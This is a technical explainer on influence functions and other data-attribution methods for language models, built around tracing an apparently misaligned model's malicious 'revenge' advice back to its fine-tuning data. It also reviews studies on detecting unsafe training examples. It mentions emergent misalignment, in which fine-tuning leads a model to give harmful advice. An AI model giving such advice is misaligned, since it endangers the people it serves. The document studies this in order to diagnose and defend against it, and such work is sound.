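For the same reason, leaving a word out of the loss doesn't remove it from the score. The word still affects the activations of every token after it.

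This mixing makes heatmaps of token influence easy to misread. Grosse and colleagues warn that the contribution at one position in a training text is not the influence of that token, because the activation there also depends on the tokens before it and the error signal on the tokens after it. If attention gathers the content of a sentence at a punctuation mark, the heatmap highlights that mark. The highlighting is also off by one token, because the update happens at the token before the one being predicted. In their example, the heatmap marked "President" when the name that mattered was "George".

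### A worked example with two axes

A real gradient has one entry per weight, but two entries are enough to reproduce the failure. In this example, the first axis represents harmful advice and the second represents legal language. The curvature is the same along both, so the Hessian doesn't affect the ranking of training examples.

A response contains six behaviour tokens and five legal ones. Each behaviour token has a gradient of $(0.3, 0)$ and each legal token a gradient of $(0, 1.0)$. At the output, these are plausible sizes for tokens with probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.2. The query's gradient is the sum, $(1.8, 5.0)$. Now score two training examples:

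- A harmful answer with no legal language has a gradient of $(2, 0)$ and scores $1.8\times 2=3.6$.
- A harmless legal text has a gradient of $(0, 2)$ and scores $5.0\times 2=10$.

The harmless legal text ranks first by a wide margin, even though the response contains more behaviour tokens than legal ones. A harmful answer with a little legal language, say $(2, 1)$, scores 8.6 and ranks second. The response would need 17 behaviour tokens of this size, instead of six, for the purely harmful answer to outrank the legal text.

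The revenge response has 27 words in its asides and 64 outside them. If all 64 counted as behaviour, each word in the asides would have to contribute about 2.4 times as much as each of the others for the asides to dominate. The ratio in the example is 3.3. The true threshold is probably lower than 2.4, because many of the 64 words are ordinary function words.

The example also assumes that the legal tokens all push in the same direction. If the five incidental tokens were instead about five unrelated subjects, each with its own axis, a training text that matched one of them would score only 2, and the harmful answer would rank first. Incidental tokens therefore distort the ranking more when they share a theme. Grosse and colleagues expect something similar in real models, where directions for a text's overall topic should be correlated across its tokens, while those for grammatical roles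 may be largely independent. The asides about privacy, identity checks and speech laws are close enough in subject for their contributions to add up. Malice also runs through a whole response, so its contributions may add up just as much.

Unequal curvature could fix the ranking or make it worse. The harmful answer ranks first only if the loss is more than about 2.8 times as sharply curved along the legal axis as along the harmful one. *Steering by Influence* gives some reason to expect this, since it argues that the correction favours influence specific to a concept. But half of the answers in the opinions dataset are misaligned, so many examples bear on the harmful axis. The curvature could well be higher along that axis, and the correction would then shrink the harmful answer's score more than the legal text's.

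### Has anything failed?

A defender of influence functions can argue that the ranking is correct, since legal text did make the remarks about speech laws more probable. The retraining results of Yeh and colleagues give this argument some support, because removing examples chosen largely for their shared words changed the prediction.

The score may be accurate but based on the wrong quantity. It uses the log-probability of one string of words, while the investigator cared about the model's tendency to give malicious advice. If that is the problem, even an exact Hessian and unlimited computing power would return the same legal texts.

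Estimation error is a separate problem. In this case, the score misestimates the quantity it is meant to measure, and the legal texts had no particular effect even on the response's wording. Kreer and colleagues point out that the Kronecker approximation in EK-FAC introduces errors that remain however much data is used to fit it. When they repeated an EK-FAC computation on Pythia-2.8B with the same settings, the results sometimes changed, probably because the curvature estimate depends on randomly sampled model outputs.

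They also measured how well influence scores predict losses. They fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter Pythia model 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, and compared the actual losses on other passages with the predicted ones. The average correlation was 0.22 for EK-FAC, 0.20 for gradient similarity and 0.11 for their own method, with standard deviations all above 0.1. The model is tiny and random halves of the Wikipedia passages differ only subtly, so the correlations might be higher for a larger model trained on more varied data. But these figures are for predicting the loss itself, not an abstract behaviour.

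An investigator can tell the two problems apart by removing the top-ranked legal examples, retraining with several random seeds, and comparing the results with those from removing the same number of random examples. This requires measuring both the log-probability of the original response and how often the new model gives malicious answers to a range of prompts.

| Log-probability of the response | Rate of malicious answers | Likely explanation |
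|---|---|---|
| Falls about as much as predicted | Unchanged | Badly chosen measured quantity |
| No change beyond random removal | Unchanged | Estimation error |
| Falls about as much as predicted | Falls | The examples did contribute to the behaviour, whatever their topic |
| No change beyond random removal | Falls | Estimation error, in a ranking that happens to be useful |

The test works only if the group of removed examples is fairly large. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000, removing 500 examples with an average score of 10 is predicted to lower the log-probability by 0.5, which makes the response about 39% less probable. The effect of removing a single example would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. It also helps to look at the change token by token, because if the legal texts affected only the wording, the fall should be concentrated in the asides.

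A test that takes less compute is to train the finished model a little further on the legal examples, instead of retraining it, and check whether the loss on the response drops. This is closer to what influence functions approximate in neural networks, so if the loss doesn't change, the estimate is wrong even about the effect it is meant to approximate.

Neither result exists for the revenge response. The retraining experiments by Kowal and colleagues measured how malicious the models became, which is the outcome most people care about. They can show that one ranking is more useful than another for removing malice, but not whether the weaker ranking was inaccurate about the loss or was accurate but the loss was the wrong thing to measure.

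## How to tell whether a ranking follows wording, topic or format

A training example can resemble a query without showing the behaviour under study. It may contain the same words, cover the same topic, or use the same answer format, such as a single letter or a numbered list. For the revenge response, a bank's sign-up page that mentions "identity verification" would share words, an essay on surveillance would share the topic even if it used none of the same words, and a harmless paragraph of instructions would share the format. Real texts often share more than one of these, so reading the top examples rarely shows which one raised their scores.

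The four checks below are ordered from least to most work. They test what a ranking depends on, but only retraining can test whether the top examples changed the model.

### Check 1: compare the ranking with a keyword search

BM25 scores a training text by the query words it contains. It makes no use of the model, so it gives a baseline for what shared words alone can achieve. For a query $q$ and a training text $z$, the score is

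$$\sum_{w\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_w}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_w}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,L/\bar L\right)+f_w}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts, $N_w$ is how many of them contain the word $w$, and $f_w$ is how often $w$ occurs in $z$. $L$ is the length of $z$, and $\bar L$ is the average length of the training texts. The parameters $k_1$ and $b$ are often set to 1.5 and 0.75.

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. Among 10,000 texts, a word found in 9,900 of them has a weight of about 0.01, and a word found in 50 has a weight of 5.3. The fraction limits how much repeating a word can raise the score. In a text of average length, it is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two and 2.17 for ten, and it never reaches 2.5. Each occurrence counts for less in a longer text.

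The check is to rank the training set with BM25 and count how many of its top 100 texts are also in the influence function's top 100. With 10,000 training texts, two unrelated lists would share one text on average. If they share 60, a keyword search would have found most of the influence function's top 100. BM25 is worth running again with only the incidental words as the query, because a large overlap with that list points to distractor tokens.

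The best evidence on how the two kinds of ranking compare comes from fact tracing, which looks for the training texts that taught a model a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 580-million-parameter model on Wikipedia sentences, each with a name blanked out. They then traced facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first and 0.5 if the first such sentence always comes second.

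BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn scored 0.49 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 0.62 with pretraining checkpoints, and the best combination of gradients and activations scored 0.68. The comparison even favoured the model-based methods, because they only had to rank a few hundred candidates that always included the right sentences.

A gradient method can also match words more crudely than BM25 does. For the fact that the composer Kenneth Leighton played the piano, TracIn's top three sentences were about Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray, and a church on Leighton Road. BM25's top three all came from a sentence about the composer. TracIn's result is less surprising given that it worked best on the embedding layer, where only shared words count.

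The order reversed on invented facts, where TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. Akyürek and colleagues made up 5,000 entities, each with several names such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and phrased every relation in two ways. This reduced the overlap in wording, but the invented facts were also new to the pretrained model. It may have partly known many of the real facts, and a partly known fact leaves little gradient to trace. That difference may explain the reversal as much as the reduced overlap does.

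Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. On real facts from the earlier benchmark, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 26% for the best gradient method. They then planted false facts, for example by changing "Italy" to "Canada" in half of the training examples where the answer was "Italy", and traced the false answers the model learned to give. On these, BM25 found 31% of the sources and gradient cosine found 63%.

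This test still does not rule out overlap in the answer. For example, a training example that says a cheese was created in Canada counts as a source for the false claim that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, so a method that merely matches answers would do well.

Paraphrasing the query helps to separate wording from topic. *FASTTRACK* (2024), another fact-tracing study, reports that BM25's precision and recall fell by a wide margin after paraphrasing. If rewording the query changes an influence ranking as much as it changes BM25's, the ranking probably depends on wording. A ranking that stays the same depends on more than wording, but that could still be the topic. A paraphrase also changes each token's probability, and therefore the size of its gradient, so the test needs more than one paraphrase.

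An influence ranking can disagree with BM25 and still be right. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced 5,415 facts through all 365 million passages used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, corrects each gradient for curvature, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, and takes its cosine similarity with the query's gradient.

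Each ranking was evaluated on how high it placed a passage that states the fact and on how much its passages changed the model. A passage's effect on the model is the change in the probability of the correct answer after training the finished model for one step on that passage alone. The table gives the average change over the top ten passages.

| Ranking method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Change in the answer's probability |
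|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer about two and a half times as much. In a smaller search over Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

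The one-step test somewhat favours gradient methods, because a gradient score approximates the effect of such a step. That can't fully explain the results, since the plain dot product of gradients did very badly. It tended to return long, irrelevant passages, which have large gradients. Jiao and colleagues found the same split with full retraining. BM25 was far better at finding the supporting texts for real facts, but removing a gradient method's top ten examples left Pythia-1B with 37% of its answers correct, compared with 49% after removing BM25's top ten.

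Some of TrackStar's odd results are clues to how the model reached its answer. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top-ranked passage was a biography of a different man called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed from the name. If so, the shared name was the reason for the answer, and a ranking that returned only passages stating where Shumye died would have missed it.

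### Check 2: split the score by token

BM25 can show that a ranking resembles a keyword search, but not which words account for a particular score. The influence score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the query and one from the training text, so an investigator can find each token's contribution by adding up its pairs.

Grosse and colleagues split the score by training token to show where in a passage the influence arises. This takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass already produces the activation and error signal at every position. If the high values fall on words that also occur in the query, the passage matches the query's wording. If they fall on related terms that the query doesn't contain, the passage probably matches its topic. The values are approximate, for the reasons given earlier about heatmaps.

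Splitting by query token is more useful for finding distractors, because it shows which words of the response a training text made more probable. In the worked example with two axes, the harmless legal text had the top score of 10, all of it from legal tokens. The harmful answer with a little legal language scored lower, at 8.6, but 3.6 of that came from behaviour tokens, which were the ones the investigator cared about.

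Splitting an influence score fully by token requires a separate gradient for every query token. For a first look, two gradients are enough, one from the loss on the behaviour tokens and one from the loss on all the others. The two scores add up exactly to the original score.

For a table of every pair, the weight-perturbation method of Kreer and colleagues may be cheaper. The perturbations are noisy training steps that stay close to the finished weights, and the influence between training token $s$ and query token $t$ is

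$$-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_s,\ell_t),$$

the covariance of the two tokens' losses over the perturbed models, with its sign reversed. In this convention, a negative score means that training on one token should make the other more probable.

One set of perturbed models gives the whole table, which has 80,000 entries for a query of 200 tokens and a training text of 400. EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for every token. But it needs only one curvature estimate for any number of queries, so it takes less compute when an investigator wants to score many whole texts.

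The table separates matches of wording from matches of meaning, such as "objectives" with "goals". But the illustrations by Kreer and colleagues use correlations instead of covariances, which can mislead someone looking for distractors. The score for the whole text is the sum of the covariances, not the correlations, and a correlation leaves out how much each token's loss varies. Suppose two pairs of tokens both have a correlation of 0.5, but the losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one pair and 1 in the other. Their covariances are 0.005 and 0.5, so the second pair contributes a hundred times as much to the score.

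Neither kind of split detects format well. A preference for one-letter answers or confident prose may show up weakly across many positions, or only at the start of the answer, where the reason for it isn't obvious from a heatmap.

### Check 3: vary behaviour, topic and format separately

In most training sets, the behaviour is correlated with other features. Harmful answers may be shorter than harmless ones, or more often about one subject. A ranking that puts harmful answers first could therefore be following length or subject instead of harmfulness.

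The remedy is to write probe texts that break the links. The influence formula works for texts that were never in the training set, in which case the score estimates the effect of adding them, so no retraining is necessary. For the revenge response, an investigator could write malicious and harmless answers, some about law and some about other subjects, and average the scores in each group. These figures are invented:

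| | About law | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 12 | 4 |
| Harmless | 9 | 1 |

Making an answer malicious adds 3 to its score, and making it about law adds 8, so the ranking depends more on topic than on malice. Someone who saw only the top group, malicious answers about law, might have concluded that the method had worked. The same design can test the effect of format if you write each probe once as a list and once as prose.

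Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, carried out the most systematic test of format. They took questions from five benchmarks, which covered trivia, reading comprehension, school maths, science and predicting the output of code. They then rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats, making 35 datasets. The formats fell into three classes:

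- **Binary:** true or false, yes or no.
- **Four options:** labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- **Structured text:** the answer inside a small piece of JSON, a data format used in programming.

For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the embedding and output tables so that shared answer tokens could not directly produce a match through those tables. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over every pair of examples, one from each dataset.

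The raw average cosine between two noisy datasets, A and B, would understate how well they match, so it was divided by $\sqrt{c_Ac_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within each dataset. For example, if the within-dataset averages were 0.25 and 0.16, a measured cosine of 0.08 would become 0.4.

The corrected cosine was near 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same class of format, and near zero between datasets with the same task and questions but different classes of format. This pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of post-training. It also held between formats that share no answer tokens, such as A–D and 1–4, so the datasets match in format rather than wording.

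However, the design gives content little chance to affect the results. An answer such as "True" or "B" contains nothing about science or arithmetic, and only the JSON answers spell out the content. By contrast, a long malicious response has hundreds of tokens that could carry its topic or behaviour. Kim and colleagues also tested only gradient cosine, so their results may not apply to influence functions with a curvature correction.

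Kim and colleagues found signs of the same preference in published data from LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning examples that should improve a model on a target benchmark. The LESS developers had released the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three targets, and Kim and colleagues sorted these by answer format.

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the selection relative to the pool |
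|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Single letter | 3.7 times |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | Step-by-step reasoning | 2.4 times |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | Short answer | 1.9 times |

Letter answers made up 0.9% of the pool, so even at 3.7 times that share they were only about 3% of the examples chosen for MMLU. The share of long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection. The ratio for BBH depends on how the data is labelled, and falls to 1.7 if every example from a source of reasoning problems counts as step-by-step reasoning.

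Kim and colleagues acknowledge that examples in the target's format often raise benchmark scores, so matching the format isn't necessarily a mistake in LESS either. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the chosen examples teach the same skill. Someone tracing malice would make a similar mistake by concluding that examples with the same tone or layout are its source.

Chang and colleagues wrote their queries from set templates, such as "is located in the following country", and many top-ranked texts largely resembled the template. They reduced this format effect by estimating part of the curvature from the queries themselves, which gave less weight to directions common to all the queries. The mean reciprocal rank on Wikipedia sentences rose from 0.295 to 0.365.

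### Check 4: add harmless examples that look harmful

A decoy is a harmless example that closely resembles the harmful ones. Decoys should land near the bottom of a ranking that depends on the behaviour, and near the top of one that depends on surface resemblance.

Jiao and colleagues hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and checked how well each method ranked the unsafe examples first. They then repeated the test with 66 to 121 decoys, mostly refusals of harmful requests. One decoy is a refusal to explain how to treat women as the Taliban did.

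The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Pythia-1B, averaged over three sets of unsafe examples. The area is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one, and below 0.01 for a random order in this test.

| Method | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 | 0.326 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 | 0.466 |
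| LESS | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| Similarity of last-layer activations | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

All the methods that used the fine-tuned model lost accuracy, and EK-FAC lost the most. Activation similarity also lost accuracy, so the weakness isn't confined to gradient-based methods. The accuracy of WildGuard, which classifies each text as safe or unsafe, hardly changed.

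On unsafe examples from JailbreakBench, EK-FAC fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.373. The set had 70 unsafe examples and 100 decoys, and a method that ranked all 170 above the ordinary conversations, but in random order, would score about 0.41. EK-FAC had apparently got its perfect score by recognising the general look of these examples, and could not tell a harmful answer from a refusal.

LESS did much better on another set, XSTest-response, where it scored 0.724 without decoys and 0.734 with them. On the third set, ToxicChat, gradient cosine's score rose from 0.106 without decoys to 0.362 with them. One set of decoys is therefore not enough to judge a method.

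Jiao and colleagues attribute the errors to similarities of style. But their decoys also share a topic with the unsafe examples, because both begin with a harmful request. For example, a refusal about genocide denial has the same subject as an answer that helps with it. To separate the two explanations, an investigator would need refusals on unrelated subjects and harmless answers on the same subjects as the unsafe examples, as in Check 3.

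The choice of query affected the score even more than the decoys did. In the results above, the queries were prompts with reference answers from the unsafe datasets. When Jiao and colleagues instead used Pythia-1B's own most unsafe responses, EK-FAC's score on JailbreakBench without decoys dropped from 1.000 to 0.007, which is what a random order would give. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients. The earlier arithmetic may explain the noise, since the gradient of a model's own response reflects only how that response was unusual for the model.

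This is a problem for anyone tracing a real incident, because their query is almost always something the model said. The result comes from one small model and may not hold for others. But a decoy test that uses reference answers as queries could make a method look far better than it will be in use, so it's safer to test with the same kind of query as the investigation.

### Evidence that rankings can reflect more than the surface

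There is evidence that influence rankings can reflect more than surface resemblance. In the comparison by Grosse and colleagues, the top passages for "continue existing" went from sharing phrases with the query to sharing its theme as the model grew. Chang and colleagues found a related trend in models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Larger models, and models trained for longer, had more top-ranked passages that stated the fact.

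Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed case in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

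If a model had memorised its maths answers, the top documents should contain those answers. The answer appeared among the top 500 documents for only 7.4% of the maths problems with the smaller model and none with the larger one, compared with 55% and 30% of the factual questions. Many of the arithmetic steps did appear elsewhere in the 5 million documents, so missing data doesn't fully explain their absence from the top 500.

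The highly ranked documents often contained a method for solving the problem. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers.

A page about slopes shares a topic and several words with a question about slopes, so the top-ranked documents alone can't prove that the model had learned a procedure. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation between their scores. They concede that the formatting of the worked steps accounts for some of the correlation between the maths problems. They also searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed some highly influential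 documents.

These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who point out that they compared fine-tuning examples that had very short answers, while Ruis and colleagues traced full worked solutions back to pretraining documents. A worked solution has many tokens that can carry a procedure.

The ranking also depends on the pool of candidates, because a feature can change the order only if some candidates have it and others don't. Fine-tuning data often mixes single letters, short answers and essays, so format can separate the examples sharply. Few web pages are laid out like an assistant's answer, so subject and method probably affect the order more when the candidates are web pages.

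The curvature correction could be another reason. Ruis and colleagues used it, while Kim and colleagues did not, and a widespread format may be one of the common directions it discounts. But the correction is a weak safeguard at best, because EK-FAC, which applies it, lost more accuracy in the decoy tests than the uncorrected methods did.

Using a larger model may also help, but nobody has run the format test at the scale where Grosse and colleagues saw the clearest abstraction. The largest model Kim and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and format still dominated the rankings at that size.

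Work on emergent misalignment is closer to the less favourable evidence. It usually traces a fine-tuned model's response back to a fine-tuning set, and the harmful and harmless halves of that set may differ in form. In the revenge case, only the benign half presented several views, so a method that responded only to format could have separated the halves without detecting malice.

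## Repairing the query and the score

The legal asides affect the ranking only through the query's gradient, so one way to repair the ranking is to change that gradient and keep the rest of the method. An investigator can subtract the gradient of a harmless response that contains the same asides, leave the asides out of the loss, or average the gradients of many queries whose incidental words differ. The investigator can also keep the query and change the curvature correction or the scale of the score.

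The table applies these repairs to the two-axis example, where the query's gradient is 1.8 on the harm axis and 5.0 on the legal language axis. A good repair would rank the harmless legal text below both harmful answers.

| Repair | Harmful answer (2, 0) | Harmful answer with some legal language (2, 1) | Harmless legal text (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Subtract a response with all five legal tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
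| Subtract a response with four of them | 3.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Score only the behaviour tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Average ten queries on unrelated topics | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Average ten queries that all mention law | 3.6 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Four times the curvature along the legal axis | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Divide by the length of the training gradient | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

### Subtract a matched harmless response

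A contrastive query uses two responses to the same prompt. One, $q^+$, shows the behaviour, and the other, $q^-$, doesn't but is otherwise as similar as possible. The score is the difference between their influence scores:

$$I(z,q^+)-I(z,q^-)=\left(\nabla L(q^+)-\nabla L(q^-)\right)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

A positive score means the training example favours the malicious response over the harmless one. As the right-hand side shows, the investigator can subtract the two gradients before scoring anything, so a contrast needs one more gradient per query but no further pass over the training data. Most of the extra work is writing the second response.

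In the example, suppose the harmless response contains the same five legal tokens with the same gradients, and its other words contribute nothing on either axis. The legal tokens cancel, the query's gradient becomes (1.8, 0), and the legal text scores 0. If the harmless response contains only four of the legal tokens, the gradient is (1.8, 1.0) and the legal text scores 2.0. This is still below the harmful answer's 3.6, so the harmless response doesn't have to match every legal token.

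A contrast also helps with the weak gradients of probable words. In the earlier example, subtracting the gradient of "forgive" from that of "attack" gives $(-0.1, 0.1)-(0.9, -0.9)=(-1, 1)$, which is ten times as long as the gradient of "attack" alone. This length doesn't depend on the probabilities, because each gradient is $p-e_y$ and the shared $p$ cancels.

But this is exact only at the first word where the responses differ. After that, the preceding text differs, so even identical asides have somewhat different gradients. If fine-tuning has made harmless answers improbable, the words of $q^-$ may also have much larger gradients than those of $q^+$. The top-ranked examples could then be the ones that made the particular wording of $q^-$ unlikely. Changing as few words as possible and averaging over several harmless responses should both limit the problem.

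A contrast can also remove part of the behaviour being traced. If the training data taught the model to justify harm with legal-sounding claims, the asides are part of that behaviour, and a contrast with a harmless response that repeats them would hide their role.

The method dates from at least 2022. *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering* (2022) subtracts one candidate translation's gradient from another's to trace mistranslated months and country names. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, apply the same idea to false statements in summaries. They point out that a classifier with two labels has little need for a contrast, since making one label more likely makes the other less likely. A language model has many possible outputs, so an example can make the correct output more likely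 without making the wrong one less likely.

To test their method, they swapped place names in some of the reference summaries of a news dataset, for example writing "Belfast" where the article and the original summary had "London". Each kind of swap affected 0.4% to 1.2% of the training data. They trained a summarisation model on the altered dataset and collected five of its errors for each swap. For $q^-$ they used each incorrect summary with the place name corrected.

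Their full method also trains one copy of the model for a few steps towards the correct outputs and another towards the errors, then compares each training example's loss under the two copies instead of multiplying gradients. It then trains a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest and uses it for the final ranking. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for the London–Belfast swap, where 100 is a perfect ranking.

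| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Full method | 96.4 |
| Without the classifier | 86.5 |
| Without the contrast | 17.7 |
| TracIn | 2.1 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.8 |

The contrast mattered far more than the classifier. But this test suits the contrast unusually well, because each error is a single word and the correct word is known. Changing one name would not make an answer that recommends violence harmless.

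Ladhak and colleagues also tried the full method on real errors, using 20 hand-corrected summaries from a model trained on *New York Times* articles. About 18% of that model's summaries named a person who wasn't in the article. After they removed the 50,000 top-ranked training examples and retrained, the rate fell to 5%. Removing the same number of examples chosen with TracIn left it at 18%.

### A controlled test on grammar and facts

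The inserted errors show that a contrast can find examples that someone planted. Sindlinger and colleagues asked whether it also finds the ordinary text from which a model learned something. Their test had three steps:

1. **Isolate a property.** They found every training sentence with a given property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and made a second corpus without those sentences.
2. **Check where the model learned it.** They trained one model on each corpus and kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
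3. **Score the training data.** They ranked the sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property, a measure called precision at 10.

The models used the GPT-2 small or medium architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. Another model, used for facts, was trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. To limit computation, about 5 million sentences were ranked instead of the whole corpus.

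Each grammar query was a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is grammatical. For facts, the pair was a true statement and the same statement with a wrong answer. The score was the contrast defined above, except that all gradients were first scaled to the same length. The table gives the best result among the three attribution methods tested, for the 5.6-billion-token model on grammar and for both models on facts.

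| Property | Example | Precision at 10 | BM25, given the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% | Lower |
| Wh-island effects | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% | About the same |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
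| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

The 86% is uncertain because it rests on at most 87 of the 1,000 pairs. Only pairs that the model trained without existential "there" sentences got wrong could serve as queries, and that model still chose correctly in 91.3% of them, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. Filtering also barely lowered the models' accuracy on the facts, which left only 52 usable facts for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

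BM25 probably gets a perfect score on reflexives because the test leaves it only "himself" to search for. Both sentences in a pair contain "the", "boy" and "hurt", so the subtraction cancels these words, and almost any sentence that contains "himself" has the property being tested. For facts, the same subtraction leaves only the name of the answer, so BM25 can't distinguish a sentence about Warsaw and Poland from any other sentence about Poland.

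The influence scores also depended heavily on the exact word. Of the sentences with a reflexive that K-FAC returned, fewer than 3% used a different reflexive from the query. For negative polarity items, where "anymore" might match "ever", the share was about 30%. A contrast removes the words that the two responses share, but it cannot separate a behaviour from the words that express it. For a malicious response, it could find other texts about attacks with weapons and miss texts that encourage harm in different words.

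Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked the sentences using only the correct member of each pair. For existential "there", wh-island effects and facts, the rankings were fairly similar to those from the contrast. For negative polarity items and reflexives, the correct sentence alone was not enough. An investigator can't know in advance which kind of case they have, but running both versions takes little extra work. A large difference between them suggests that incidental words shaped the ranking from the correct sentence alone.

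Reflexives remained hard even with the contrast. On average, K-FAC's contrast was no higher for sentences with a reflexive than for those without, although some reflexive sentences reached the top ten.

Even when precision is low, the remaining sentences may be relevant. Most of the grammar sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but shows that "boy" goes with a masculine pronoun.

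The results for facts are harder to defend. In the Wikipedia model's top ten, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only one are much more common in the corpus and may have taught the model which answers are likely in general. They would then be real influences, but someone looking for the source of the fact would not find it in them.

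### Score only the behaviour tokens

An investigator can also leave the asides out of the loss, rather than cancel them, by summing over only the chosen tokens. The rest of the computation stays the same. In the example, this leaves the six behaviour tokens, so the query's gradient is (1.8, 0) and the legal text scores 0. If the investigator includes one legal token by mistake, the legal text scores 2.0, as it does when a contrast fails to match one.

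This adds almost no computation, but some software doesn't support it. For instance, the EK-FAC implementation that Kreer and colleagues used could only score whole completions.

Somebody also has to decide which tokens express the behaviour. A person can mark them in a few responses, and a safety classifier or a language model could do it for thousands. The choice is easy for an insult, but malice may depend on a whole paragraph of individually harmless words. In the revenge response, the claim that the weapon's sellers "only require identity verification" is about identity checks, but it also makes an illegal purchase sound easy. Careful people could disagree about whether to mark it.

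Token selection has two further weaknesses that a contrast partly avoids. It doesn't strengthen the weak gradients of malicious words to which the model assigns high probability. It also leaves some legal content in the score, because the activations at later tokens still carry that content.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, describe the same dilution in long unsafe responses. They report that the unsafe tokens had disproportionately strong gradients, unlike the behaviour tokens in the two-axis example, but that their signal was still weak because harmless tokens far outnumbered them. Incidental words can therefore dominate a score through their number as well as the size of their gradients.

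They replaced the query instead of choosing tokens. A safety classifier flagged fewer than 200 of more than 40,000 training examples, and people checked these by hand. They then used the confirmed unsafe examples as queries to search the rest of the data. This avoids the stray remarks in any one model response, but it needs a classifier that can already recognise the behaviour. It also finds data that resembles known unsafe examples rather than data that led to a particular response.

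On unsafe examples from ToxicChat, the method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.52 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.45 for WildGuard, the best of the classifiers. On XSTest-response, WildGuard scored higher, with 0.86 compared with 0.74 for the method.

Pan and colleagues also removed each method's top 100 examples and retrained. On XSTest-response, the retrained Llama model gave unsafe answers to one of only 20 test prompts (5%), compared with three (15%) after filtering with WildGuard. A replication should also leave the query examples out of the ranking, because they come from the training set and would match themselves.

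### Average over many queries

The investigator can also collect several responses that show the same behaviour on different subjects and average their gradients. Averaging preserves what the responses share and shrinks anything specific to one of them. It does not require marking tokens or writing harmless responses.

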